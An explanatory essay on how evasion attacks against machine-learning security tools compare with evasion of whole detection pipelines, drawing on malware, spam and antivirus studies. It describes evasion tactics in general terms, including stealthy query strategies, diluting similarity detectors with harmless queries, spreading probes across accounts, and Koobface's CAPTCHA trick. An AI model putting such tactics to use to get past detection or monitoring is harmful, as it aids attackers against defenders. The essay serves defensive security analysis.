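# Evading one classifier versus evading a whole security system

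## How detection pipelines work and how an evasion is scored

Many security products use machine learning to separate harmful files, emails, web pages and accounts from harmless ones. In an evasion attack, someone alters a harmful item so that it gets past the software but still does its harm. Academic researchers usually measure success against a single trained model. They alter a few hundred malicious items and report the percentage that the model now labels benign.

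Mail providers and companies seldom rely on a single model. They run a detection pipeline, the full set of automated and human checks that decide what happens to a file, message, page or action. Each check that can block, flag, allow or pass on an item is a layer. An attack that gets past one layer nine times in ten might get past the whole pipeline nine times in ten, one time in twenty, or never. The evasion rate for the whole pipeline depends on how the layers connect and whether they tend to miss the same items, and the rate for one layer doesn't show either.

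Vendors publish little about their designs. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) point out in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* that outsiders can only partly infer how commercial products work. For their experiments, they adopt the common assumption that these products run checks in sequence, from those that need the least computation to those that need the most.

### One attachment, from the mail server to the analyst

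Suppose a criminal emails a fake invoice to a company's accounts department. The attachment is a Windows program that will encrypt the company's shared files so that the criminal can demand a ransom.

The mail service first checks where the message came from. A reputation system rates an item by how common, old or trusted its file, sender, account or address is. Microsoft lists address and domain reputation among the outermost checks in Defender for Office 365, its protection product for business email, followed by checks for forged senders and compromised accounts. Reputation checks might stop a message from a week-old domain, but they would probably let through one from a real supplier's hijacked mailbox, which has sent ordinary invoices for years. According to Microsoft, the path a message takes also depends on each organisation's configuration, so two customers of the same product may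 run different pipelines.

The next layer checks for signatures, which are patterns of bytes that analysts have extracted from known malware. A match normally produces a malware verdict within hundredths of a second. The same layer often holds an allowlist of digital fingerprints of files known to be harmless. Signatures are precise but catch only some malware. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, gathered about 2,700 public signature rules and found that they matched 24% of the malware in one collection and 34% in a later one. Vendors' private sets may well do better, but a newly built malicious program can match nothing until somebody has analysed it or a closely related program.

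A static classifier then examines the file without running it. It measures features of the file, such as which system functions the program imports and how its bytes are distributed, and a model trained on labelled examples turns those measurements into a score. The operator chooses the threshold above which the system labels a file as malware. Most published attacks on malware detectors target this layer.

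If doubt remains, the pipeline can run the file in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records the file's behaviour. Microsoft calls this step detonation and places it after the ordinary malware scan and before delivery. One university's help page, *Safe Attachments for Email*, says it delays messages by around 30 seconds. Sandboxes have strict time limits, some malware stays inactive when it detects one, and some files can't be analysed at all. *SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) describes a research pipeline built around an emulator, a program that imitates Windows and needs fewer resources than a sandbox. Its behaviour-analysis layer could not process 39% of the files in one collection and 45% in another. A pipeline needs a rule for classifying such files. SLIFER counts them as benign, because counting them as malicious would have raised false alarms on the second collection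 from 6.4% of harmless files to 26%.

If the message arrives and the accountant opens the attachment, the program runs on a real computer. Antivirus software there can observe the program's behaviour as well as its file. *Malware Bytes* (Holt and Raff, 2024) contrasts this advantage with its own models, which use only the file. A program that rewrites thousands of documents in a minute looks like ransomware regardless of its bytes. Many companies add endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records behaviour on a computer and alerts analysts.

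An analyst then triages the alerts or uncertain items, deciding which deserve investigation. Holt and Raff estimate that a deep analysis of a single file takes days or weeks of work, so very few files get one.

### What the attacker is supposed to want

A threat model describes what an attacker wants and can do. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes the four elements that the literature normally uses: goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. Most evasion research uses what may be called the isolated-classifier threat model, which assumes that the attacker faces one model and succeeds when that model gives the wrong label.

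When the target is a single classifier, the attacker's goal is to make it give the wrong label. Knowledge covers the model's training data, the measurements it uses and its algorithm. A white-box attacker has all of this, while a black-box attacker has only the model's outputs or a substitute model. Capabilities are what the attacker can change and observe, such as whether they can alter a file, submit it and see the score. The strategy depends on the goal, knowledge and capabilities. A white-box attacker can calculate which small changes lower the score fastest. A black-box attacker can submit many variants and keep the ones that help, or use a transfer attack, which is developed against a substitute model and then tried on the real target.

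It is still normal for a study to define the attacker's goal as making a malware classifier label malware as benign. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) gives this goal to both its white-box attacker and its black-box attacker.

The criminal with the fake invoice wants a ransom, though, and under that goal all four elements change. Fooling the static classifier does not help if the sandbox then exposes the program. The attacker also has to know the whole route. As Apruzzese and colleagues note, somebody who knows everything about a model and nothing about the processing in front of it has only limited knowledge of the system. The attacker's capabilities usually shrink, because a mail service does not return a score when it rejects a message. But more strategies are available, since the attacker may ignore the model altogether. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an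 attack on image recognition in which an early processing step turned the submitted picture into a different one. The attack worked even though the model labelled the new picture correctly.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who build or run AI systems about how often outsiders have the access that papers grant them. Only 4.1% described a system that met the conditions for white-box evasion by a third party. The figure rose to 34.6% when access to the model itself was not required. 48.1% said that outsiders could not query the model at all. Only 13.7% of the respondents' companies were in cybersecurity, so the percentages describe AI in industry generally. Malware scanners may differ in either direction. For example, an attacker can buy a copy of an antivirus product more easily than a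 copy of a bank's credit model.

Many realistic attackers know something about a system but not everything. The 2026 study by Ponte and colleagues defines four such attackers. One has only a substitute model, another has extracted the signatures, a third has extracted the static classifier, and the best informed has extracted both. In their tests, attacks carried over to the complete system more often when the attacker knew more. None of the four targets the sandbox layer directly, because the team knew of no stable public tools for doing so. They therefore expect their robustness figures to be optimistic.

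### What 88 papers tested

The best evidence on research habits is a survey in the same article by Apruzzese and colleagues. It covers 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and selects the 88 that present attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Of those 88, 52% were about evasion, 63% used images as test data, and only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. The 5% figure looks low against the survey's own list of papers, which marks twelve of the 88, or about 14%, as using malware, phishing or network data. On either count, security tools were a small minority of the targets.

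Only 20% of the papers experimented on real machine-learning systems, including popular downloadable models as well as commercial services. In none of those systems were both the workings and the outputs hidden from ordinary users, as they are in a spam defence. Nearly 80% of all the papers attacked a single model without reproducing any other part of a pipeline. Apruzzese and colleagues do not call any of these studies wrong, but they criticize the body of work as a whole for what it leaves out.

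Later counts are narrower. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) looked at evasion papers from two of the four conferences in 2023 and counted 21 on attacks and 4 on defences, so it cannot be used to update the 20% figure for real systems. There is no count for Windows malware, but Ponte and colleagues wrote in 2026 that research still concentrates almost exclusively on isolated models, and that the only available way to test a complete system is to build an attack against one model and then try it on the system.

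### Five ways to combine verdicts

How much a wrong label helps the attacker depends on the rule that combines several verdicts into one action. Five rules cover most designs, and real products mix them.

Under the simplest rule, any layer can block an item, so an attacker needs every layer to miss the same item. SLIFER works this way. It checks a file with signatures, then static models, then emulation, and stops at the first alarm. Facebook's defences against spam are broadly similar, with four layers that a spammer has to get past.

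Other systems add scores from several components, so whether evading one component is enough depends on how much the others contribute. For example, a mail service might quarantine any message that scores at least 10 points. If an unfamiliar sender adds 4 points, an unusual file type adds 3 and the static classifier adds 5, the total is 12 and the message is quarantined. An attacker who alters the file until the classifier adds only 1 point lowers the total to 8, and the message is delivered. If the sender had a worse reputation and added 7 points instead of 4, the same alteration would lower the total only to 11, and the message would still be quarantined.

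An override is a rule or model whose "allow" verdict cancels suspicious results from other checks. Allowlists are a common example, and one that requires an exact fingerprint is hard to abuse because any change to the file changes the fingerprint. A learned override is easier to abuse, as the 2019 bypass of the antivirus product Cylance showed. Engineers also use a milder form of override to save time. In some of the 2026 designs by Ponte and colleagues, the static classifier has two thresholds. It labels files that score above the upper one as malware and files below the lower one as benign, and sends only those in between to emulation. Emulation takes about 8.1 seconds per file, compared with 0.26 seconds for the classifier's measurements. But when the team set the "benign" region too wide, attackers could defeat the entire pipeline by evading the static classifier alone.

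A router selects which later scanner examines an item. It doesn't classify the item as malicious or benign, but a wrong selection can keep a malicious file away from the one scanner that would have detected it. Gmail's attachment scanning uses a single neural network as a router, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that the security of Gmail's malware classifier depends in part on that network.

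Finally, a pipeline can act automatically on clear cases and send uncertain ones to analysts. A partly successful evasion may then backfire, because lowering a score from "certainly malicious" to "doubtful" sends the case to an analyst. Designers can also reserve certain alerts for analysts regardless of the model's score. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of language models that sort security alerts, tested a pipeline with this policy. Most attacks in the test reached analysts through alerts that the model was not allowed to decide.

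The rule that combines model outputs can itself be the weak point. For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They found that vulnerabilities often came from the ordinary program logic that joined the outputs of several models, and more accurate models would not have fixed those flaws.

### The arithmetic of getting through

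Three percentages are easy to confuse. The component evasion rate is the share of malicious items that get past one layer tested alone. The end-to-end success rate is the share that reach the attacker's goal with the whole pipeline running. The conditional evasion rate, which connects the two, is the share of items missed by earlier layers that also get past the next one.

If any layer can block, and getting past all of them is enough for the attacker, then for layers A, B and C:

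*end-to-end success = P(past A) × P(past B, given past A) × P(past C, given past A and B)*

The probability that an attack succeeds end to end is the product of the conditional evasion rates. This follows from the chain rule of probability and holds even if the layers are not independent. If the attack also requires another step, such as an accountant opening the file, the conditional probability of that step is another factor in the product.

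A hypothetical pipeline has a static classifier, a sandbox and a behaviour monitor, which attacks evade 90%, 30% and 20% of the time, respectively. These rates alone do not determine how often an attack evades the whole pipeline.

| Arrangement | Calculation | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|
| Any layer can block; misses are independent | 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.20 | 5.4% |
| Any layer can block; misses overlap as much as possible | 0.90 × 0.333 × 0.667 | 20% |
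| Any layer can block; sandbox and monitor never miss the same file | 0.90 × 0.333 × 0 | 0% |
| Fooling the classifier skips the other layers | 0.90 | 90% |

Of 1,000 malicious files, the behaviour monitor misses 200, so at most 200 can get through, which gives the 20% figure. In the worst case for the defender, those 200 are all among the 300 that the sandbox misses, and those 300 are all among the 900 that the classifier misses. The conditional miss rates are then 300 out of 900 for the sandbox and 200 out of 300 for the monitor. Misses are correlated when layers fail on the same items more often than independent layers would. The 90% in the bottom row arises because a file that the classifier passes never reaches the sandbox or the monitor, not because of correlation.

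Correlated misses are common in practice. Ponte and colleagues ran SLIFER's four detectors separately on 17,500 unaltered malware files, and they missed 66%, 26%, 25% and 59% of the files. If the detectors' errors were independent, about 2.5% of the files would get past all four. The assembled pipeline missed 11%, more than four times as many, because some malware is hard for several methods at once. Holt and Raff note that a combination of detectors gains most when its members' errors are uncorrelated, which is why some users valued their unusual byte-based model even though it was less accurate than commercial products.

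The SLIFER experiments also provide measured values for the formula with an attacker present. The team took 1,000 malware files that the pipeline's strongest static classifier had detected and altered them with an automated attack. Of these, 388 got past that classifier, a component evasion rate of 38.8%. When the team ran those 388 through the complete pipeline, 14% got through. The end-to-end rate is therefore 0.388 × 0.14, or about 5.4% of the original 1,000, which equals the invented figure above by coincidence. Half of the files that got through did so because they crashed the analysis, which the team's policy treated as a benign result. If crashes counted as detections, the end-to-end rate would be about 2.7%. The same experiment can therefore yield 38.8%, 14%, 5.4% or 2.7%, so a reader who sees only one of these numbers needs to know what it is a percentage of.

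Rates from separate papers can't simply be multiplied in the formula. All the rates must refer to the same altered items, because a change that helps against one layer may hurt against another. In the 2025 study by Ponte and colleagues, some alterations meant to mislead a classifier inserted content from a harmless program and triggered a signature, although the harmless program itself did not trigger it. A test of the classifier alone would have counted those files as successes. Isolated tests can also underestimate the risk of evasion. Ponte and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that an attacker can concentrate on the files that consistently evade the whole pipeline, so an average over all files can make a system look safer than it is.

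Persistence matters as well. An attacker with a 5.4% chance per attempt who makes twenty independent attempts has a chance of at least one success of

*1 − (1 − 0.054)²⁰ ≈ 0.67*

or about 67%. Where one infected computer is enough, this is the figure that matters, and it makes a pipeline that stops almost 95% of attempts look a good deal less comfortable.

But attempts are rarely independent. A file sent to the same pipeline twenty times will mostly get the same verdict each time. A failed attempt may also lead the defender to block the sender or write a signature, which lowers the odds that later attempts succeed. An attacker who learns from each failure raises those odds. Evtimov and colleagues report that attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, even when they knew the software and the model thoroughly. They recommend that systems stop processing inputs from anyone who has submitted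 several suspicious ones.

Some studies build repeated attempts into the score. In the 2026 experiments by Ponte and colleagues, a file counts as evading if any of several attack methods succeeds on it. This is a sensible measure of the worst case, but the resulting rate is normally higher than the success rate of any one method.

### Late detections and false alarms

Reputation checks, signatures, the static classifier and a sandbox that holds the message can all stop the fake invoice before the accountant can open it. Behaviour monitoring acts once the program is running, and an analyst may review the alert hours later. Email products can act both before and after delivery. Microsoft describes scanning messages before they are delivered and a "zero-hour auto purge" for those already in the mailbox. The same documentation describes a Monitor setting that delivers the attachment first, then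 tracks what happens with any threat.

Whether a late detection counts as a defeat for the attacker depends on the attacker's goal. Ransomware may need only minutes, so an alert that an analyst reads hours later comes too late to prevent the damage. A spy who hopes to read a company's mail for a year has almost completely failed if discovered on the second day. An end-to-end success rate should therefore account for time by measuring the share of attacks that reach their goal before the defence acts. The order of the layers can help the attacker. Ponte and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that where static analysis runs on the computer and the sandbox runs in the cloud, an attacker who evades the early layers may gain enough time to compromise the machine before the sandbox returns its verdict.

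False positives, harmless items that the system treats as harmful, limit how strict a defender can make each layer. A company that scans 100,000 harmless files a day with a false-positive rate of 1% will interrupt somebody's work 1,000 times a day. Holt and Raff explain that antivirus developers have designed around this limit from the start, since home users abandon a product that keeps stopping legitimate programs.

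A low limit on false alarms forces the operator to set a high threshold, which lets malware with middling scores pass. The SLIFER results show how much malware this can miss. With its original threshold, the strongest static classifier raised false alarms on 0.28% of harmless files in the second collection and caught 75% of the malware. With a lower threshold, on a held-out half of the same collection, the same classifier caught 95%, but false alarms rose to 7.1%. When the threshold is high, an attacker doesn't have to lower a file's score as much to get through.

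Extra layers tighten the limit further. When any layer can block a file, a harmless file must pass all of them, so false alarms accumulate. Tested separately on the second collection, SLIFER's four detectors had false-positive rates of roughly 0.9%, 4.8%, 0.3% and 0.8%. These add up to 6.8%, and the complete pipeline's rate was 6.4%. To keep four such layers below 1% in total, when their errors fall on different files, a designer can allow each layer only about 0.25% on average. Each layer will then miss more malware than it would if allowed the full 1%.

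Signatures make a false-alarm limit harder to meet because they have no threshold to adjust. In the 2025 study by Ponte and colleagues, the public rules alone raised false alarms on 0.89% to 0.96% of harmless files, which left almost none of a 1% allowance for the classifier. For their 2026 system, the team kept only the 236 rules that had not fired on any harmless training file.

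## Facebook's four layers against spam

Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, describe the site's defence against spam as a funnel with four layers: automation, access, activity and application. Most papers on evading spam filters are about attacks on models that examine the content of a post. At Facebook, such models belong to the application layer, at the bottom of the funnel.

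### A spam post's way through the funnel

In the article's example, a spammer wants to post a pornographic picture with text that tempts people to click a link. Suppose the spammer controls a few hundred accounts and has written a script that posts from all of them.

The automation layer checks whether a program is behind an action. It is the most general check because it covers reading as well as posting, whether or not the visitor has logged in. It would stop a crude script before any model had examined the picture. It would also stop an attacker who submitted hundreds of slightly different pictures within a few minutes to learn which ones Facebook accepts.

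Even a script good enough to pass for a person needs an account to post, and the access layer checks whether the poster obtained that access legitimately. Most malicious activity comes from fake accounts or real ones that attackers have taken over. Some attackers use fake advertiser accounts or stolen access tokens, which let a program act on a user's behalf.

If some of the accounts look genuine, the activity layer checks whether they interact with other people, choose actions and act at a speed typical of ordinary users. Professional spammers find it hard to behave normally because few people buy fake sunglasses from a stranger, so each post earns almost nothing and they have to post a great deal. A patient spammer who posts rarely and imitates a normal user may well get past this layer. Apruzzese and colleagues consider that acceptable because few spammers will put in so much effort for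 so little return. The argument is convincing for spam, but less so for an attacker who needs only one message to reach one victim.

Only the application layer examines the picture and the text. The three layers above it don't depend on what a post contains, so they work against many kinds of abuse. They can do little about an ordinary user with a real account who posts nudity, hate speech or an offer to sell a gun, because the account and its behavior may look normal. Content models are meant to catch those posts, along with any spam that gets past the other layers. If the earlier layers work well, most violations that reach the content models are small in scale and come from real people.

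### Shared suspicion and hidden verdicts

The layers pass information to one another. If the access layer rates an account as suspicious but not suspicious enough to block, the activity layer can give it a lower rate limit, so it can post less often than other accounts. An account that barely passes one layer therefore has a harder time passing the next. A stolen account with years of normal history, however, would probably pass the access layer easily and also keep a generous rate limit. This is one way the layers' misses can become correlated.

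When a layer flags something as malicious, Facebook decides how to respond in a separate stage. It might ban the user, remove the post, require the user to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs), or take no immediate action. The same post can get different responses at different times. A spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell whether the script, the account, the posting pattern or the picture led to its removal, and may spend days altering the picture when something else was the cause.

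By 2011, Facebook was hiding its responses from attackers. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes an earlier design that checked every read and write on the site, about 25 billion actions a day, often within 50 milliseconds. Suspected phishers could still see their own messages, but the intended victims could not. The engineers thought of defence as a cycle in which attackers start a campaign, Facebook detects it and responds, and the attackers eventually notice and change their methods. Hiding the response makes attackers slower to notice it.

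The engineers preferred evidence that costs attackers money to alter. Anyone can reword a message for free, but sending it from many internet addresses takes a network of hijacked computers or rented relays. They also valued speed over accuracy. In their example, a classifier with 2% false positives today, when an attack has reached 1,000 users, is better than one with 1% tomorrow, when the attack has reached 100,000.

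The 2011 system used policies written by analysts rather than a four-layer funnel. These policies combined the scores of several classifiers and triggered a response, such as blocking an action or disabling an account. One sample policy moved a private message to the spam folder if the message contained a link and two classifiers, apparently one for fake accounts and one for bad links, both gave high scores. A spammer could have evaded this policy by lowering just one of the two scores, although another policy might still have caught the message.

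Neither article reports how much spam any layer catches. Stein and colleagues explain that Facebook could measure this by suppressing a policy's response for a small group of users. Analysts could then see, for example, whether people rejected the friend requests that a classifier had marked as unwanted. They published no results. When Apruzzese and colleagues write that attackers must bypass every layer, they are describing how Facebook built the system. Without catch rates, nobody outside the company can use the success-rate formula to calculate a spam post's chance of getting past all four layers, which might be one in ten or one in a hundred thousand.

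### Probing without clear feedback

Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" when the people subject to it may not learn whether it acted, when, or why. Many security tools fit this description. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) point out in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* that outsiders cannot query the software companies use to detect intrusions in their network traffic, so attacks that rely on a model's internal calculations are hardly practical against it.

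Hospital software that looks for improper access to patient records is another case. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* examines a 2023 attack in which a doctor or nurse hides one improper request among covering requests chosen to look innocent. When the attacker had the complete access logs, the attack succeeded for 77% of the improper requests and 100% of the covering ones. With partial logs, the rates fell to 70% and 25%. Even the partial logs held about 24,700 requests a week, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 a week.

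An attacker who can see the system's decisions still needs many queries. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only whether the system allows or blocks each item, and changes the item step by step until it gets through. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr report in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) that the first such attack on image classifiers needed more than 100,000 queries to reliably find small changes that fooled the classifier, and that later attacks needed ten to a thousand times fewer.

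*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* measured how visible this probing is. It tested attacks on two versions of a small image classifier, without any of Facebook's layers. One version was trained normally, and the other was also trained on attack images to make it more robust. Without monitoring, all 100 trials of each attack succeeded against both versions. A white-box attack needed an average of 7 queries against the ordinary model and 21 against the robust one. A black-box attack that could see the model's scores needed an average of 63 and 72, respectively.

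Each new query in these attacks is a slightly altered copy of an earlier one, so the team added detectors that compared each query with the previous 50 and raised an alarm if it was too similar to any of them. To win, the attacker now had to fool the classifier before setting off the alarm. The table gives the number of wins in 100 trials.

| Detector | White-box attack, ordinary model | White-box attack, robust model | Black-box attack, ordinary model | Black-box attack, robust model |
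|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares pixel values | 35 | 6 | 34 | 24 |
| Compares general-purpose fingerprints | 49 | 13 | 17 | 8 |
| Blacklight, a published fingerprint method | 41 | 7 | 24 | 13 |

The black-box columns are more relevant to a service like Facebook. An attacker with a full copy of the model could do all the probing on their own computer, where no detector would pick it up.

The attacker can also adapt by mixing harmless queries in among the attack queries. This raised the number of successful attacks against Blacklight and the robust model from 7 to 25 for the white-box attack and from 13 to 23 for the black-box attack. With still more harmless queries, the success rate approached 100%, because the earlier attack queries had dropped out of the detector's memory. This takes extra queries, and the attacker has to guess how long the memory is. On Facebook, the extra posts would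 also have to get past the automation and activity layers.

An attacker could also evade such a detector by spreading the queries over many accounts. The defender would then have to compare submissions across all accounts, which might cause false alarms. Blacklight produced no false matches in a test on about 132,000 ordinary images and voice recordings, but that result may not carry over to a social network, where people constantly repost the same things. Stein and colleagues report that chain letters sometimes reached 1% to 5% of all communication on Facebook within minutes, and a detector based on similarity alone could flag every copy.

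### The price of a flagged query

Researchers usually count an attack's queries as if they all cost the same. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that a blocked picture costs the attacker far more than an accepted one, since it may lead to a suspended account. They propose to calculate the cost as

*cost = all queries × basic cost + flagged queries × extra cost of being flagged*

Existing attacks do badly by this measure. In tests on a standard image classifier, between 50% and 84% of their queries received the label the attacker was trying to avoid. The attack that used the fewest queries needed 328 for a typical picture, and the classifier would have flagged 244 of them.

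The reason is how these attacks search. Suppose the attacker has a picture that the system blocks and a heavily altered version that it allows, and wants to find the point between them where the decision changes. If there are 1,000 steps between the two, halving the remaining range each time takes about ten queries, and the system flags about half of them. Moving one step at a time from the allowed version can take hundreds of queries, but the system flags only the last one. The study's title refers to a puzzle with the same structure, which is to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible.

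Using searches of this kind, Debenedetti and colleagues reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Some versions needed only a few times as many total queries, but others needed 350 to 1,420 times as many. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticizes the earlier stealthy attacks for sending millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and proposes attacks that keep the combined burden of both low. Uploading millions of items would be easy only if nobody were watching the attacker for automation.

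The team also tested both attacks on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The stealthier attack typically made 311 queries per picture, of which 79 were flagged, while the original made 225, of which 172 were flagged. The detector is meant to receive such pictures, and nobody is punished for sending them. To estimate how many accounts the attacks would use up on a real platform, the team applied Meta's published rules from 2023, which bar an account from posting for a day after seven violations. Under those rules, the stealthier attack would use up about 12 accounts per picture and the original about 25.

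That is the number of accounts needed to get one picture past one model, assuming a clear and immediate verdict on every upload. Facebook's other layers could raise the number by linking the accounts or blocking them early. An attacker could lower it by waiting a day and reusing the same accounts, at least until the penalties grew. The estimate is useful mainly because it measures the difficulty in accounts, which a spammer has to buy or steal, rather than in queries.

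Papers have reported attacks on image classifiers with success rates above 95% using fewer than 1,000 queries. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, ran such attacks directly against commercial cloud services and found them less effective, even though these services answer every query.

### Judging the model or the system

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* concludes from results like these that researchers should judge the security of the system rather than the model. It compares probing a classifier with guessing a password. Login pages lock an account after several wrong guesses, and a fair test of a login page includes the lock. Research on evasion usually leaves out such limits and lets the attacker probe the classifier as often as necessary. A proposed defence also has to protect the model on its own against every attack a reviewer can imagine.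 All 31 evasion defences in a widely used open-source toolkit either filter the model's inputs or change the model itself.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, reach a similar conclusion by counting costs. A robust model is harder to fool, but it is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs and can cost 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train. Suppose that every attack on the normal model succeeds, that the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on anything else, and that all errors cost the same. If training costs are ignored, the robust model breaks even when

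*loss of accuracy = accuracy of the normal model × share of inputs that are attacks*

If the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. Layers in front of the model strengthen the case against robust training because they reduce the share of attacks that reach the model. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack does as much damage as an ordinary mistake. If it does ten times as much, the robust model needs to be only about 86% accurate.

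Raff and colleagues apply their argument to several known attacks. In one, researchers copied the spam model of the email security company Proofpoint, using scores that its product had left in email headers, and then used the copy to evade the original. Raff and colleagues see no particular need for a remedy because, according to Proofpoint, the attack left several other parts of the detection system untouched. They give no figure for how many of the altered emails those parts would have stopped. For the 2019 Cylance bypass, however, they count robust machine learning among the only workable remedies.

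Practitioners and academics argued over the same question on Twitter in July 2022, in an exchange reproduced by Apruzzese and colleagues. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if somebody used them at scale. Battista Biggio, a prominent researcher on such attacks, answered that his group had only wanted to show that some kinds of model were much less secure than others, and had never tried to bypass a whole product. Both positions are reasonable, because Berlin had mass campaigns in mind, whereas academics tend to imagine a subtle attacker with one target, who would give Sophos much less to notice.

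The main objection to relying on the system is that part of its strength comes from secrecy. Security engineers have long held that a defence should work even if the attacker knows how it is built. A reviewer of the article by Apruzzese and colleagues distinguished defences that withstand repeated queries from defences that work only because the attacker doesn't know what the defender is doing. Apruzzese and colleagues replied that real attackers do lack this knowledge, so a defence that stops them has practical value. That is true as long as the knowledge stays hidden, which is hard to guarantee when attackers can keep experimenting and employees can leave.

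Attackers have adapted to Facebook's defenses. Stein and colleagues report that phishers switched to hijacked computers and relays when the company began using internet addresses to spot them. Malware called Koobface got past Facebook's CAPTCHAs by showing them to the owner of the infected computer, with a warning that the machine would shut down unless the owner solved them. Koobface solved about as many CAPTCHAs as human users did.

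Adding layers also doesn't guarantee much if they share a weakness. In a 2020 malware contest that Apruzzese and colleagues describe, the winning defenders combined signatures, a static classifier and a layer designed to anticipate attackers who query the detector repeatedly. Their system stopped 77% of the malware submitted in the attack round. But the winning attackers used a simple, known method to get all 50 of their altered files past it and every other detector. Attackers could see the detectors' scores, so the contest is better evidence about layering than about hidden verdicts.

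A more robust model can also improve the rest of the system. In the experiments with Blacklight, replacing the ordinary model with a robust one cut the white-box attacker's wins from 41 to 7 and the black-box attacker's from 24 to 13. The robust model forced the attacker to send more queries, so the detector had more chances to flag them. Raff and colleagues accept that robustness belongs in a company's long-term plans, because as ordinary security improves, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. They recommend it sooner for governments, banks, and companies that supply models for other firms' products.

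Monitoring helps least against a transfer attack, because the attacker uploads only the finished picture. There are no earlier queries to compare it with and no flagged attempts to punish. Debenedetti and colleagues note that such attacks succeed less often than those tailored to the target. But if a real person posts the picture from a real account, the automation, access and activity layers are unlikely to stop it, and the result depends on the content model.

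## What later layers catch among the malware that earlier ones miss

Facebook publishes no catch rates for its layers, but testing laboratories regularly publish them for antivirus products. The laboratories' figures show how much malware a layer catches after the previous one has missed it. They can't give the success rate of a tailored attack, because the tests use malware from ordinary circulation that hasn't been altered to defeat a particular product.

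### Three chances to stop the same file

In March 2026, AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) tried 10,000 malicious files on each of 20 consumer antivirus products, using default settings on Windows 11. The testers scanned the files with the computer offline, when a product can use only what is stored on the machine, and again online, when it can also consult the vendor's servers. They then ran every file that no scan had detected, still online, so that behaviour monitoring could act on it. A product failed on a file if it didn't prevent or undo all of the file's changes within a set time. The test covers malware that arrives by USB stick or network drive or is already on the disk, so web filters could not block it.

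Three products with very different profiles show what each stage contributed. The counts for the two scans are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Product | Missed offline | Missed online | Compromised the computer | Offline misses removed by going online | Online misses stopped when the file ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 4,390 | 1,180 | 83 | 73% | 93% |
| McAfee | 1,390 | 80 | 3 | 94% | 96% |
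| ESET | 360 | 330 | 7 | 8% | 98% |

Panda's offline scan missed twelve times as many files as ESET's, yet both products ultimately stopped more than 99% of the malware. Panda's offline scan missed 43.9% of the files, the next layer missed 26.9% of those, and the last layer missed 7.0% of what remained, so 0.83% of the files evaded all three. A researcher who tested only the offline scanner would conclude that 44% of ordinary malware gets past Panda. McAfee depends heavily on its servers, while ESET's local scanner detects nearly everything that its online scan does.

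A better scanner doesn't guarantee a better final result. Trend Micro's online scan missed about 660 files, little more than half as many as Panda's, but 91 files compromised the computer, compared with 83 for Panda. Across the 20 products, the final stage stopped between 76% (Malwarebytes) and 99% (Kaspersky) of the files the online scan missed.

Those percentages don't measure behaviour monitoring alone. The products were online when the files ran, so some late detections may have come from the vendors' servers. AV-Comparatives also note that a few products detect some files offline that they miss online, because the local scanner is more aggressive when it can't check a file against the vendor's allowlist. The testers didn't run those files, so the last column of the table may include a few detections that belong to the first stage rather than the final one.

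The choice of files probably raised the products' scores. The testers stopped collecting malware at the beginning of February and concentrated on common threats, so vendors had about a month to learn of even the newest files. But the testers also trimmed a slightly larger collection to 10,000 by discarding old files that every product had detected, which lowered the scores a little. False alarms also differed widely. Panda wrongly flagged 54 harmless files, ESET 16, McAfee 14 and Kaspersky 2.

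### Engines that miss the same files

A second antivirus product doesn't always add a second layer. Eight of the 20 products use a scanning engine developed under another brand. Avast, AVG and Norton share an engine, and they had identical offline, online and final scores and identical false alarm counts. A company that used one of them to check its mail and another on its laptops would be paying for two products that miss much the same malware.

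Engines from different vendors still overlap, though less. Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues measured this in *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (2009), using 1,599 malicious Windows files collected between February and August 2008 by honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attacks. They submitted each file once a day for up to 30 days to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many vendors' engines. They tested the signature engines of 32 products but none of the products' other layers, and counted any alarm as a detection.

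No engine caught everything, although the best one failed in only 0.027% of its daily tests. Of the 496 possible pairs of engines, 163 did better than that engine alone, including 91 that missed nothing. Some pairs gained nothing over their better member, because the weaker engine missed everything that the better one missed. Pairing the six weakest engines, which failed in 23% to 98% of tests, with one another helped very little, and 14 of their 15 pairs still failed more than 10% of the time.

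Gashi and colleagues suggest that pairing a weak engine with a strong one is a good compromise between cost and detection, since none of the 84 such pairs failed in more than 1% of tests. But each of the strong engines failed in less than 0.6% of tests on its own, so that result is little evidence of what the weak engine added.

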